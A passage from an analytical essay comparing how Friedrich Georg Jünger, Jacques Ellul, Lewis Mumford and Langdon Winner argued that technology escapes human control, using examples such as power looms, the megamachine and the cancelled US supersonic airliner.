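# Friedrich Georg Jünger, Jacques Ellul, Lewis Mumford and Langdon Winner on technology that escapes human control

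## Jünger's account of technology as a self-expanding apparatus

Autonomous technology is the idea that technology follows its own course and that human purposes do not effectively govern it. It is closely related to technological determinism, the view that technical change takes its own path and shapes society more than society shapes it. In the twentieth century, the German essayist Friedrich Georg Jünger (1898–1977), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, the American historian and critic Lewis Mumford and the American political theorist Langdon Winner wrote books on versions of autonomous technology. People design, finance and repair the technology, and the dispute is over whether anyone's purposes steer the combined result, so the idea does not require machines to have minds. Writers on artificial intelligence have since taken up parts of the argument.

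### A nationalist changes his mind

Jünger volunteered for the army in 1916 and came home from Flanders badly wounded. In the 1920s he wrote for nationalist magazines, and in a 1926 manifesto he granted that technology had a dangerous course of its own but held that human will controlled the weapons it supplied. In the master's thesis *Friedrich Georg Jünger, Die Perfektion der Technik*, Marchioni (2017) dates Jünger's distance from National Socialism to the beginning of the 1930s. The Gestapo interrogated him over a poem he published in 1934, and again in 1937 after the arrest of his associate Ernst Niekisch. Crew, in *Interview on F. G. Jünger*, places him among the dissident conservatives who stayed in Germany in "inner emigration".

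His book on technology is a response to one by his elder brother, the novelist Ernst Jünger. In *Der Arbeiter* (The Worker, 1932), Ernst defined technology as "the way in which the form of the worker mobilises the world". The "form" is a new human type, at home among machines, and Ernst thought at the time that this type could turn the upheaval to advantage. Friedrich Georg kept much of the description. He too saw a worldwide mobilization of people and materials, and counted the soldier in an industrial battle as a worker. But he rejected Ernst's optimism, and Marchioni calls the result a kind of negative of Ernst's book.

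Jünger wrote *Die Perfektion der Technik* between the spring and summer of 1939, and friends read it from 1940 under the title *Illusionen der Technik*. By Marchioni's account, British bombing destroyed the first copies in Hamburg in 1942. Jünger, in a 1953 preface included in the Polish edition, *Perfekcja techniki* (2016), remembered losing set type there. The Frankfurt publisher Vittorio Klostermann then printed 3,000 copies of a revised text, nearly all of which were destroyed in the raid on Freiburg of 27 November 1944. In the same preface, Jünger wrote that Victor Hammer, a printer in Lexington, Kentucky, had a manuscript and set out with his son to make nine copies by hand, and that they reached page 60. Klostermann finally published the book in March 1946, and Henry Regnery published the English translation, *The Failure of Technology*, in 1949.

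### Why the apparatus expands

Jünger writes about the apparatus, the interlocking machinery that modern life depends on together with the organization of people it requires. It includes power stations, railways, factories and the staffs that run them, but not a craftsman's tools. Jünger claims that the apparatus grows because of the way it works, and he scatters his argument for this over many short chapters.

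Jünger argued that technical organization as a whole increases the amount of work. Most people believe that machines save them work and give them leisure because, in his view, they look at one machine at a time and do not see the work that has moved elsewhere. Every machine is the product of a great deal of earlier work, and once it is running it needs operators, mechanics and suppliers.

Some of those places are mines and oil fields, where Jünger's second premise applies. Dhamma's *The machine organization gives nothing* (2022) transcribes a passage in which he describes the machine's "hunger" and argues that "What is euphemistically called production is really consumption." He held that a healthy economy preserves the substance it works with, while industry depletes it, however rational its methods of drilling and mining. A machine with three times the output of its predecessor is a technical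 advance, but it also uses up material faster. As resources dwindle, firms have to improve their equipment and rationalize again, which speeds up the depletion. Jünger insisted that scarcity comes first, and that people who think a wealth of inventions makes old equipment obsolete have confused cause and effect. His example is artificial fertilizer, which keeps overworked land producing crops without interruption and leaves a population that could no longer feed itself without it.

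Jünger argued that since even the smallest mechanical process consumes more energy than it produces, the sum of all such processes cannot create abundance. The physics is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A pump at an oil well creates no energy, yet it can bring up far more than it burns, and people ordinarily call such a surplus abundance. The argument supports only the narrower point that the surplus lasts as long as the stock of oil does. Technicians who read the book pointed to solar power, the energy of the sea and nuclear chain reactions, which is the right kind of answer to that point. In the 1953 preface Jünger mostly mocked them, writing that consumption had gone so far that people had to look around for new methods of exploitation, and that there was surely something to be had on the moon.

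Machines also need people in the right places at the right times. Jünger used "organization" in a narrow sense, to mean all the effects that the development of machinery has on human beings. Marchioni quotes his example of a 30,000-ton motor ship, where the size of the vessel and its engines determines what the crew must do. Similarly, a household that installs a telephone also joins a centrally administered network. A factory worker has to organize whether he likes it or not, and as the machinery spreads, the state has to add legal compulsion.

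Jünger then tied organization back to scarcity, arguing that nobody needs to organize what is plentiful. Whaling needs rules because whales are limited in number, and the better the equipment for tracking and killing them, the fewer remain. Organization therefore distributes poverty, as he put it, and it spreads as what remains unorganized shrinks, until nothing is left to distribute and organization collapses. But whaling is an awkward example for him, because its rules exist to keep whales in the sea. He also mentions trout streams that only the owner may fish, because the owner restocks them. Both cases are signs of want, as he says, but they also show people organizing to limit consumption, and his argument holds only if such restraint is rare or useless.

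Jünger argues that organization leads to still more machinery because of the technician, by whom he means anyone who thinks about work purely as a process to improve. The technician perfects the motor car and welcomes as many cars as possible. Jünger says the technician has never asked whether it makes sense for every adult in a large country to own one, because that question leads outside technology. Nobody else can ask it either, because the people who know enough are specialists serving technical organizations. When congestion, shortage or disorder results, the specialists treat it as a technical problem.

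In the chapter on wealth, which *FG Jünger on Forms of Wealth and Technical Impoverishment* (2021) reproduces, Jünger names two driving forces, "the technician's urge for power" and want. Want leads to rationalization, which leads to more consumption and more organization, and these lead to new want. The theory therefore doesn't attribute a will to the machinery, and it is less mysterious than the talk of hunger suggests. It is also easier to dispute, since each link is a tendency, and a law or a cheap new source of energy could break the circle at any of them. Jünger asserts that nothing will break it, but he doesn't show this.

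### Perfection, and who owns the machines

The German *Perfektion* in Jünger's title means completion, the finished state towards which technical thinking works, and is not meant as praise. Jünger recognized that state by its automatism. He thought that machinery that repeats its function uniformly and by itself set modern technology apart from that of every other age. In an automated factory the worker no longer intervenes in the process but supervises it, joined to the machine, Jünger wrote, as if to a rigid prosthesis. By 1953 he was calling the end state "saturation". He thought that people had by then solved the problems of extending machinery and that resistance to it was fading, so they would have to turn from solving technical problems to studying how the solutions affect communal life.

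Jünger did not think this process aimed at profit, unlike most critics of industry, who saw the engineer as a servant of capital. He wrote that the technician "will ruin even a profitable enterprise" if it refuses his demands for rationalization, as quoted in a review in The European Conservative. The inventor of the power loom drove the weaver into the factory without meaning to enrich the factory owner, and accepted that result without guilt.

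Jünger's most provocative political claim was that it "makes no difference" whether the capitalist, the proletarian or the state controls the apparatus, because poverty comes from technical thinking itself and not from who owns the apparatus. In his view, unions and workers' parties don't help, because workers who unite are meeting a condition of technical progress, that everything must be organized. They seek control of the apparatus in the mistaken belief that this will ease their lot. In the 1953 preface Jünger added that capitalists and socialists, Indians and Chinese, politicians and scientists all agreed that the technical sphere must expand.

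Jünger's claim that ownership makes no difference has some force for coal seams, since a state mine empties a seam as surely as a private one. It is much weaker for miners, as Jünger partly recognized. He conceded that complete freedom of contract had made workers slavishly dependent on employers until its abuses led the state to intervene. If legislation could change that, then politics made a difference to workers. He fell back on the narrower claim that dependence on the machinery survives every change of owner, which may be true.

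### Does machinery save labour?

The premise about labour is the easiest to test. In the English version, Jünger claims that machine labour "never and nowhere" reduces the amount of manual labour. In the 1946 German, he claims only that machine work does not reduce manual work *auf das Ganze gesehen*, "seen as a whole". Only the German claim is worth testing, because any single job in which a machine has replaced manual labour refutes the English one, and such jobs are easy to find.

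The following invented figures show the weekly hours of work that go into making 1,000 metres of cloth, before and after a mill replaces hand looms with power looms.

| Task | Hand looms | Power looms |
|---|---|---|
| Weaving | 500 | 100 |
| Building looms (spread over their life) | 10 | 50 |
| Repairs | 10 | 40 |
| Mining and carting coal | 0 | 45 |
| Scheduling and accounts | 0 | 25 |
| **Total** | **520** | **260** |

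The mill saves 400 hours of weaving but creates 140 hours of work elsewhere, some of it heavy manual work in a colliery the weavers never see. Jünger is right that people overlook this new work, but nothing in his argument shows that it reaches 400 hours, as it must for the total to stay the same. There is reason to expect that it doesn't, because the mill pays for those hours in the price of looms and coal. If they cancelled the saving, the mill would have little reason to switch, unless miners were paid much less than weavers.

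Total labour can still rise in another way, because cloth gets cheaper and people buy more of it. If a unit of output took $h_0$ hours before and takes $h_1$ hours now, counting every row, total hours rise only when output grows by more than a factor of $h_0/h_1$, which is 2 in the example. At 3,000 metres a week the total is 780 hours, half as much again as before the power looms, and Jünger's sentence is true. Whether it is true depends on how much cloth people want, and in this case they also get three times as much cloth as before.

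Machines certainly saved a great deal of labour in single tasks in Jünger's day. *Mechanization in Industry*, a survey by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, warned that labour saving was hard to tell apart from jobs lost to changing markets, but it still estimated the savings for particular tasks. It estimated that combine harvesters saved 84 per cent of the labour of harvesting and threshing wheat with binders and stationary threshers, and that mechanical coal loaders saved 25 to 50 per cent of the labour of loading. These figures correspond only to the first row of the table, so they refute "never and nowhere" as a remark about particular tasks but leave the milder sentence open.

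Langdon Winner took up the passage in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) and called it a "classic, albeit excessive" statement of the view that advanced technology requires more of people than any earlier arrangement. He objected that Jünger looks only at manual labour and assumes that machinery affects all of it alike, whereas labour-saving devices have eliminated some tasks, refined others and created new occupations. But he kept Jünger's point that fast, precise systems require fast, precise people. A hotel clerk with a computer can book a room in any of thousands of hotels, but handles dozens of requests an hour and can give each only a few moments. The guest no longer gets the innkeeper's handwritten letter, three weeks late, recalling some detail of last year's visit. Winner added that this does not depend on rapid innovation, since a technology that hasn't changed for years can still force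 people to work at a punishing pace. He supports the point with the example of the clerk but no measurements, so it is plausible but not established.

The long-run trend in working time is relevant to a different part of the claim. Full-time workers in the industrial countries work far fewer hours a year than they did in the late nineteenth century. Part of that decline came before Jünger wrote, with the eight-hour day after the First World War.

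The fall in working hours is very damaging to Jünger's claim about leisure. He held that the technical work process allows the exhausted worker only as much free time as he needs to stay fit for work, which is hard to believe of people who work far fewer hours a year than their great-grandparents did. He could answer that unions and laws, not machines, won the shorter day. But hours fell while output rose, which required a large gain in output per hour, and the answer would also credit the labour movement with an achievement he denied it. His claim about the total quantity of work is harder to dismiss, because hours per worker do not measure how many people work, unpaid work at home, or labour in poorer countries that supplies the factories of richer ones. Shorter hours also do not refute Winner's point about tempo, because work can be more intense in a shorter day.

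### From war book to green classic

The first German critics read the book as a product of the war. Stephan Hermlin, a communist writer, called it tragic in 1947 and predicted that later generations would leaf through it as the "magnificently bleak decay product" of its epoch. The philosopher Karl Jaspers objected more precisely that Jünger had mistaken a reaction to modern warfare for a necessity that follows from technology itself. The text partly supports Jaspers. Jünger's examples of organization at its most relentless are besieged cities, blockaded countries, ships running out of food and water, and "war as it is waged today". In all these cases, supplies cannot be renewed and somebody has to ration them, but Jünger needs to prove that the same is true of industry in peacetime. Jaspers's objection applies less to the chapters about mining, smoke and poisoned water, which describe Manchester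 in the age of steam.

Later readers have mostly focused on those chapters. Jünger saw nature reserves as evidence of damage, because if people must fence off land like a museum piece, something is destroying the rest. Andreas Geyer, his biographer, reports that the book became a secret bible for some ecological activists. In 1998 the *Berliner Zeitung* compared its conclusions with those of *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report to the Club of Rome, and described the book as the right-wing prehistory of the Green party. The publisher of the 2010 German edition says it anticipated the debate on ecology and sustainability, and stresses its influence on Martin Heidegger's late philosophy. Crew notes that Heidegger read the text in May 1942.

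The ecological reading of Jünger is well founded, but he was not the first to raise such concerns. The philosopher Ludwig Klages, who influenced him, had told a youth gathering in 1913 that civilization was causing the earth's abundance to wither. Jünger also reached a conclusion similar to that of *The Limits to Growth* by a different method. The 1972 report used a computer model of population, resources and pollution, and critics could change its assumptions and run it again. Jünger gave no quantities or dates, so a reader in 1946 could not work out from his book how much coal was left or what it would take to prove him wrong.

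## Ellul's self-augmenting technique and its debt to Jünger

Jünger wrote about machinery and the people who serve it. In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1954) wrote more broadly about technique, which he defined as the totality of methods arrived at rationally and aimed at the greatest efficiency in every field of human activity. Technique includes lathes, filing systems, propaganda campaigns and ways of training teachers. Ellul thought that it had begun with machines and then outgrown them. In his account, machinery entered a nineteenth-century society that had no place for it and produced slums, noise and misery. Planners and managers then used other forms of technique to reorganize housing, work and administration around the machinery.

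Ellul (1912–1994) was a professor at Bordeaux and had been a leader in the French Resistance. His book attracted little attention in France, but the novelist Aldous Huxley recommended it to an American research centre. Alfred Knopf, who had taken to calling the project "Knopf's folly", published a translation in 1964. The book's second chapter describes the characteristics of modern technique. The argument that technique escapes control depends mainly on three of them: automatism, self-augmentation and autonomy.

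### The one best way

Automatism is Ellul's claim that once people have measured two methods and found one more efficient, they have nothing left to choose, just as nobody chooses whether 4 is greater than 3. The person who adopts the better method only records a result, which a machine could also do. Ellul said a surgical operation that has just become feasible "is not an object of choice" either.

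He also thought that technical methods eliminate non-technical ones. In his example, Lenin turned politics from a personal art into a method that let even a mediocre politician do fairly well. Opponents without a comparable method needed far more resources to hold their own. Similarly, a country under attack from propaganda can reply only with propaganda, because appeals to culture or religion are useless against it.

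The comparison with 3 and 4 works only if there is a single scale. Two ways of generating electricity may differ in cost, smoke, noise and the risk of accidents, and somebody has to decide how much each of these matters before either method can be called more efficient. Ellul came close to this problem when he noticed that some firms were dispersing plants they had earlier concentrated, and that others were giving up high output for steadier output. He replied that they had found the old method less efficient "from another point of view", but somebody had to choose that point of view. Automatism describes an organization well once it has settled what to measure, but doesn't explain how it settled that.

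### Growth by combination

Ellul used "self-augmentation" to mean that technique grows out of earlier technique, without anyone calculating or choosing the growth as a whole. Thousands of people contribute, such as factory workers who put ideas in the suggestion box and teachers who improve on Montessori's methods in their own classrooms. When enough small improvements have accumulated, the decisive step takes little more effort, and almost any competent person who works on the problem will solve it. As evidence, he pointed out that by 1939 atomic research had reached almost the same point in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France.

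One technique can lead to others in several ways. The internal-combustion engine made both the car and the submarine possible. Operational research, which began as an aid to military decisions, turned out to apply to decisions of every kind. Techniques also cause problems that only more technique can solve. Ellul's example is the kitchen disposal unit, which washes garbage into the rivers. Bacteria need a lot of oxygen to break the garbage down, so engineers have to find a way to add oxygen to the rivers.

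Ellul summed up the self-augmentation of technique in two laws. The first is that technical progress within a given civilization is irreversible, and the second is that it tends to follow a geometric rather than an arithmetic progression. He argued that the second law holds because techniques combine, and more techniques allow more combinations.

A small calculation, not Ellul's own, shows how much this reason explains. From $n$ techniques one can form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 10 techniques make 45 pairs and 20 make 190. Doubling the techniques roughly quadruples the pairs, but that alone doesn't produce a geometric progression, which multiplies by the same factor in every period. If inventors add one technique a year, the pairs go from 45 to 55 to 66, and the percentage gain shrinks each year.

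Growth depends on how many pairs of techniques combine into a working new one. Suppose that one of the 45 possible pairs among 10 techniques yields a new technique each year.

| New techniques a year, once there are 20 | What happens to the success rate | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 | Stays at 1 in 45 | Faster than geometric |
| 2 | Falls by about half | Geometric |
| 1 | Falls by about three quarters | Arithmetic |

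The combination argument is compatible with every row. To get the geometric law, Ellul would need to show that the success rate falls at exactly the required speed, and he offers no figures to support this.

Ellul's better evidence is his claim that the number of scientists and technicians had doubled every decade for a century and a half, which is fifteen doublings, or an increase of about 33,000 times. That is geometric growth in the effort put into technique, not in its results. It also has to stop eventually, because the supply of people is limited.

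In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner accepted that many people believed in exponential growth, and objected mainly to Ellul's account of how it happens. Ellul treats science and technique as identical and discovery as steady, rational addition, whereas historians of science have found conflict and radical changes of direction. Winner also concluded that self-augmentation requires a stock of existing techniques, organizations that work on them, and a universal willingness to seek and use new ones. Because people can lose that willingness, the process is less automatic than its name suggests.

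Ellul defended his account by saying that he was describing society, not individuals. As *Autonomous Technology* notes, he followed the sociologist Émile Durkheim in treating society as a reality with its own characteristics. Durkheim could study a suicide rate without explaining any one suicide, and Ellul likewise thought that one engineer's refusal would not show up in the growth of technique as a whole. He applied his laws only to that whole and accepted that any particular technique may run into a barrier.

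### Autonomy

Autonomy is the strongest of these claims. Ellul held that technique now determines the course of economics, politics and morality, rather than being determined by them. He began from the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor, who treated the factory as a closed organism and left the questions of what it makes and why outside its design. Ellul also gave the example of the police, who become more efficient as they free themselves from other considerations, including whether their actions are legal.

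Ellul made an exception for the laws of nature, but thought that people tend to get around natural obstacles by changing the living thing in the way. He took an example from the historian Siegfried Giedion, in which mechanized bakeries at first needed more stages and precautions than ordinary ones. Bakers then tried to change the bread to suit the machines, and the machines finally succeeded because the public's taste changed. Ellul thought human beings have to adapt in the same way. One test pilot gave up flying because his wife wept with joy every evening when he came home, and this made him think about accidents.

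Ellul saw only two possibilities when a government intervenes in a technical field. If it acts for sentimental, theoretical or intellectual reasons, the effect will be "negative or nil". If it acts for reasons of political technique, one technique has merely combined with another.

### What the documents show about Jünger

Much of this resembles Jünger, whose work Ellul had certainly come across. The bibliography in the English edition of Ellul's book lists *Die Perfektion der Technik* and *Maschine und Eigentum* (Machine and Property) under "Jünger, F.", in Frankfurt editions of 1949. Ellul states that he listed only works he had "actually used and cited in the text". He left out literary works on technique, and named Ernst Jünger among the writers omitted.

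Ellul cites Jünger at the end of his discussion of automatism. He wrote that nothing else can survive inside the technical circle because technique's own motion, "as Jünger has shown, tends irresistibly toward completeness." He gives only the surname, but the bibliography makes it much more likely that he meant Friedrich Georg than his brother Ernst. "Completeness" is a fair rendering of *Perfektion*, but the wording alone would not settle the question, since Ernst also expected technology to reach a definite maturity.

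Ellul takes one general idea from Jünger in this passage, that technical development drives towards a finished state. He does not mention Jünger in the pages on self-augmentation. When he discusses the exhaustion of coal, petroleum and water, where he is closest to Jünger's argument about resources, he credits the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

Ellul was also criticizing technique before he could have read Jünger's book, which was not written until 1939. In *Ecological Personalism*, Roy traces Ellul's ideas to discussions that began around 1930 with a school friend, Bernard Charbonneau (1910–1996). The two joined the personalists, a French movement that sought a spiritual and material renewal of society centred on the human person. In 1935 they drafted an 83-point manifesto that called for "an ascetic civilization", with a balanced minimum for everyone. In 1937 Charbonneau published an essay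 on the feeling for nature as a revolutionary force, in a newsletter with a circulation of eighty. Charbonneau thought that fascists, liberals and communists shared the same faith in quantifiable progress.

After the war, according to Roy, Charbonneau took the state as his subject and asked Ellul to develop the subject of technique. Ellul wrote the book between 1948 and 1950, and inscribed the Charbonneaus' copy to them as "their work as much as mine". In an introduction published with Roy's essay, the philosopher Daniel Cérézuelle describes Charbonneau's idea of the "Great Molting", a change in human life that has kept accelerating since the First World War with no one directing it. This idea is closer to self-augmentation than the sentence Ellul took from Jünger.

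Ellul's resemblance to Ernst Jünger is poor evidence of borrowing. Cérézuelle (2023), in *Ernst Jünger et la technique*, was astonished at how closely Ernst Jünger's *The Worker* anticipates Ellul. Ernst had already written that technology isn't neutral, that the people who use it become its objects, and that its parts join up into a system, though he welcomed all this and Ellul was horrified by it. But Cérézuelle shows no borrowing, and the likeness may be explained well enough by the experience of total war, from which Ernst Jünger and Charbonneau both started.

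The documents support a real but small debt to Jünger. The 1949 edition appeared while Ellul was writing, and he probably used it then, although the English bibliography lists books from as late as 1961 and so is not an exact record of what he had read by 1950. Jünger may also have influenced the laws of self-augmentation, but nothing in these documents shows that he did, and Charbonneau is the more likely influence.

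### Where the two theories differ

Jünger thought that machinery grows and that the organization of people follows from it. Ellul reversed this and held that machines now depend on technique. His theory therefore covers cases that Jünger's handles badly, such as propaganda or a new method of teaching, which can spread with hardly any machinery. The drawback is that very little falls outside Ellul's theory, because it is much harder to find an organized activity that involves no technique than to find something that is not a machine.

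They also disagree about what drives the growth. Jünger named scarcity and the technician's urge for power. Ellul wrote that "the preceding technical situation alone is determinative", and treated the people involved as a catalyst. The disposal unit and the polluted river would fit either book, because in both theories a technical remedy creates the need for another. But Jünger's cycle depends on scarcity, while Ellul's would continue amid plenty as long as there were techniques left to combine.

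This leads the two to opposite predictions. Jünger expected the apparatus to use up the resources it depends on and organization to collapse. Ellul agreed that technique exhausts natural resources, but concluded that inventions must therefore come faster to fill the gap. Technicians had given Jünger much the same answer when they pointed to solar and nuclear power, and Ellul made it part of his theory. He was impatient with forecasts of a halt. Mumford had written that mechanical progress was nearly over, and Ellul noted that servomechanisms, radar and the splitting of the atom had come along since. He thought another century of progress would be enough to make his point, and didn't claim that machines could multiply forever. But Ellul offers no more proof that invention must keep pace with depletion than Jünger did for the opposite.

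In chapter 2, Ellul is very bleak about what a person can do, and writes that anyone who claims to escape technique is "either a hypocrite or unconscious". His 1964 foreword to the American edition is different in tone. In it, he denied that freedom is part of human nature or that a law can create it. He argued that science finds only necessities, and that freedom is the act of overcoming them, which people must keep repeating. The first such act is to become aware of the necessity. He admitted that he did not yet know how to go beyond that, but asked each reader to look for ways of resisting in work, family and religious life.

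Ellul's Christianity is behind this. He had converted as a young man from a free-thinking background, and Roy reports that in the 1950s he placed his hopes for social change in the Reformed Church. In the foreword, he allows that God may intervene and change the direction of history or human nature, though he says sociology can take no account of this. A reader who doesn't share the belief loses one source of hope but can still accept the rest of the advice. Ellul also acted on that advice, helping Charbonneau in the 1970s to campaign against the state-sponsored development of the Aquitaine coast. Jünger, by contrast, had asked his readers in 1953 mainly to study what technical solutions do to communal life.

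### The airliner that Congress refused

If technique is autonomous, governments should be unable to decline a feasible technology for reasons of their own. The American supersonic airliner is a good test of this. The government had backed the project since 1963 and was paying most of the development costs, and Boeing had won the contract to build it. Opponents objected to the sonic boom, the noise around airports, possible damage to the upper atmosphere, and the expense. In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted against further funding, the Senate by 51 to 46, and the project ended.

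The Senate vote had an effect, because no American supersonic airliner went into service. The senators also seem to have made a choice rather than registered a measurement, since three of them could have reversed the result by changing sides. The Anglo-French Concorde carried passengers from 1976, which supports Ellul's view that a technique refused in one country will appear in another. But it stopped flying in 2003, and airlines went back to slower aircraft. An American company, Boom, flew a small supersonic demonstrator in January 2025, so the vote may turn out to have only delayed an American airliner, though a delay of more than fifty years is still a large effect.

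Ellul could reply that his laws concern only technique as a whole, and that aviation as a whole kept growing after 1971. This is a fair reading of self-augmentation, so the airliner does not refute that law. But the reply does not defend his other two claims, because he applied automatism to the choice between one method and another, and his dilemma covers any state intervention in a technical field.

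He could also say that Congress made the technically correct choice. Supersonic aircraft use a lot of fuel per passenger, so a subsonic jet was the more efficient method. But if Congress had funded the supersonic aircraft, he could have said that it won because it was faster. His theory doesn't explain the vote, because he could fit it to either result by choosing the measure of efficiency afterwards.

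### Can events prove Ellul wrong?

Winner makes this complaint about the whole book. On page 177 of *Autonomous Technology* he accuses Ellul of "making totally nonfalsifiable arguments" and compares the work to a hall of mirrors built to leave no way out. Ellul argues, for example, that planning and public opinion, which look like forces that might restrain technique, are products of it. Winner still admires Ellul's willingness to commit himself to a complete statement, and he thinks much of the criticism is quibbling about method.

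The dilemma about the state supports Winner's charge, since Ellul calls an intervention sentimental if it fails and political technique if it succeeds. He treats capitalism in a similar way. He reports that companies buy the patents of new machines to keep the machines out of use, and that in 1933 somebody bought working machinery from England's largest glass factory and destroyed it. Ellul takes these cases as proof of technique's power, even though people seem to be stopping it for profit, because he thinks a system that obstructs technique like this must eventually fail.

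Ellul replies in his 1964 foreword that his account is an extrapolation that "may be proved false by events". He says it would be upset if a general war destroyed technological society, or if enough people became aware of the threat and decided to assert their freedom. He compares himself to a doctor who predicts the course of a disease, knowing that the patient may recover unexpectedly or die of something else.

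This answers the charge of fatalism better than it answers Winner. Ellul does not say how one would recognize an assertion of freedom. The campaign against the supersonic airliner could count as one, or as the work of a well-run pressure group using political technique. Unless he says in advance which it is, he can explain any success for technique by saying that people failed to resist, and any defeat by saying that they resisted.

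But "totally" goes too far, because some of Ellul's predictions are specific enough to be proved wrong. He wrote that capitalism, "in spite of all its power, will be crushed by this automatism". He accepted the argument that capitalism holds technique back for the sake of profit, while communism claimed to give it free play. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and the capitalist economies kept adopting new techniques. By the standard of his own foreword, events have proved that part of the forecast false.

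## Mumford's megamachine and Winner's reverse adaptation

Jünger and Ellul described processes that nobody directs, but Lewis Mumford (1895–1990) thought that somebody usually directed them. In the early 1930s he taught a course on the Machine Age at Columbia University that grew into *Technics and Civilization* (1934). *The Myth of the Machine* (two volumes, 1967 and 1970) is about what he called the megamachine, a large, centrally commanded organization whose working parts are people.

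### A machine made of people

Mumford meant the "machine" in "megamachine" literally. Carroll (1999), who applied the idea to electrical infrastructure, quotes Mumford's definition of a machine as a combination of resistant parts, each with its own function, that operates under human control to use energy and perform work. The parts need not be wood or metal, so thousands of people hauling stone under orders meet the definition. Mumford thought kings in Egypt and Mesopotamia first assembled such machines in the fourth millennium BC.

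Mumford (1967), in *The Myth of the Machine*, traced the invention of the megamachine to an alliance between hunting chiefs and the priests of important shrines. The chiefs supplied armed men, and the priests supplied a god in whose name a chief could demand obedience from a whole country, as no leader of a hunting band had done. Together they gathered the harvest into walled granaries, and whoever guarded the grain controlled the people who needed it. Scribes recorded what came in and went out. Only the king could give an original command, and written orders let superiors check afterwards whether subordinates had obeyed.

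Mumford argues that force alone could not have concentrated so much labour. People also had to believe the "myth" of his title, that the machine is "absolutely irresistible" and will benefit everyone who doesn't oppose it. Experience gave this belief some support, since the organization that built tombs also built canals and cities. But the tombs were a heavy burden. A son of King Khafre endowed his own with the income of twelve towns, and Mumford cites a cemetery in Middle Egypt with very poor graves from the period when other Egyptians were building the pyramids. The graves are good evidence that the court drained the provinces, but not of what the people buried there believed. For that, Mumford relies heavily on religious texts and royal inscriptions, which reflect the court's view.

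In the twelfth century BC, the craftsmen who cut the royal tombs at Thebes stopped work because their grain rations were late, and officials found them the grain. It is the earliest strike on record. It happened more than a thousand years after the great pyramids were built, but it shows that a machine made of people is unusual because the people in it can agree to stop working.

### The king in the White House

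Mumford (1970), in the second volume of *The Myth of the Machine*, found the same arrangement in the United States that built the atomic bomb. In his account, the wartime president was the king and a secret group of scientists was the priesthood, while the bureaucracy, the armed forces and industry grew to carry out the work. Within a decade of the first bomb, the organization had drawn in universities, airfields, rocket sites and many other enterprises. Mumford put the cost of the atomic programme at 35 billion dollars over twenty years. He thought the threat of war kept agencies and firms cooperating when they would otherwise have gone their own ways. He saw reactors, space rockets, superhighways and underground shelters as the new pyramids. The biggest change was that the modern megamachine relied less on punishment and more on rewards, or what looked like rewards, to get people to comply.

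Mumford's comparison with the pharaohs is closest in the power to command, because an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. It is much looser elsewhere, because pharaohs did not answer to voters or a legislature. Voters can dismiss a president, and Congress stopped the supersonic airliner a few months after Mumford's second volume appeared.

Jünger thought it made no difference who controlled the apparatus. Mumford's megamachine also expands, but because rulers decide on a war, a tomb or a missile programme. Jünger also set modern technology apart from that of every earlier age, whereas Mumford held that every component of the modern megamachine had existed in the ancient one, "in fact or in dream".

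It is unclear whether the bibliographies of Mumford's two volumes list Jünger, so there is no documented influence here like the small one Jünger had on Ellul. Mumford had in any case published his first book on machines five years before Jünger wrote *Die Perfektion der Technik*. Their ideas are also only slightly similar. Both men thought that organization turns people into components, but so did many other critics of industry.

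### Walking out

In Mumford's account, the megamachine depends on a belief that makes people obey, so they can weaken it by ceasing to believe. *Autonomous Technology* quotes him as writing that mankind would need "something like a spontaneous religious conversion", which would replace the mechanical picture of the world and put human personality above machines. People could then withdraw, and Dissident Voice's *Prophet of Techno-Servitude* describes his advice as resistance and withdrawal. Mumford knew how unwelcome this advice would be. The quotation page *Lewis Mumford* reproduces a passage in which he predicted that an economy built on affluence would see its chief enemy in Henry Thoreau, who went to live in a cabin by a pond, and not in Karl Marx.

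Mumford's 1964 essay *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* contrasts large, centrally directed systems with an alternative, small-scale technics under local control. He thought the large systems run most efficiently when the people who work them "have no mind or purpose of their own". The small ones are weaker, but they have survived alongside the large ones since the Neolithic. The second volume of *The Myth of the Machine* ends by comparing technocratic society to a prison whose gates will open as soon as people choose to leave.

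On this theory, writers who call technology irresistible repeat the myth and help keep people obedient. The American anarchist Murray Bookchin made a similar complaint about Jünger and Ellul in *Hacia una tecnología liberadora*, the Spanish version of an essay from the 1960s. He said that both treated the degradation of people by machines as inherent in technology and so ended in resigned acceptance. This is fair to Jünger and to Ellul's second chapter, but less fair to the foreword, where Ellul asked his readers to resist.

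Withdrawal works only while rulers need the people who withdraw. Mumford counted conscription among the essential parts of the megamachine, yet the United States ended its draft in 1973, after years of widespread resistance, and kept its nuclear arsenal. Two officers in a bunker can look after ten missiles, whereas a pharaoh needed thousands of haulers. In the prologue to the 1967 volume, which the Spanish edition *El mito de la máquina* includes, Mumford himself warned that a dominant minority would build an all-enveloping structure designed to operate automatically. Withdrawal matters less as that structure nears completion.

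### What governs?

Langdon Winner traced his interest in the subject to a speech he heard at Berkeley in December 1964. The student leader Mario Savio told the crowd that a machine can become so odious that people have to put their bodies on its gears and levers to stop it. Thirteen years later, in *Autonomous Technology*, Winner tried to work out what such a machine might be.

He took his materials from seven books, which he treated as one tradition:

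- Oswald Spengler's *Man and Technics*
- Jünger's *The Failure of Technology*
- Karl Jaspers's *Man in the Modern Age*
- Mumford's *The Myth of the Machine*
- Herbert Marcuse's *One-Dimensional Man*
- Siegfried Giedion's *Mechanization Takes Command*
- Ellul's *The Technological Society*

Winner found "a roughly shared notion of society and politics" in these books. He built a single theory from it and corrected his sources, for instance on Jünger's view of labour and Ellul's unfalsifiable arguments. He declined to trace who had influenced whom, leaving that to someone with a different project. His list therefore shows that the books are similar, but it isn't evidence that their authors borrowed from one another. Jünger can't be the common source, because Spengler's and Jaspers's books came out in 1931, before his.

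Political scientists usually ask who governs. Winner thought this was a good question but also wanted to ask "What governs?", meaning what conditions an advanced technological society imposes on whoever holds power. For example, a city that relies on pumped water has to keep the pumps running whichever party wins the election.

Winner did not claim that machines are taking over, or, as he put it, that "the car literally drives itself". Somebody is at the wheel, but the driver's relation to the car is not what people expect from their experience with tools. He also defended the other writers against this reading, noting that even Ellul described people as desiring, thinking and deciding at every step.

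### How ends come to fit the means

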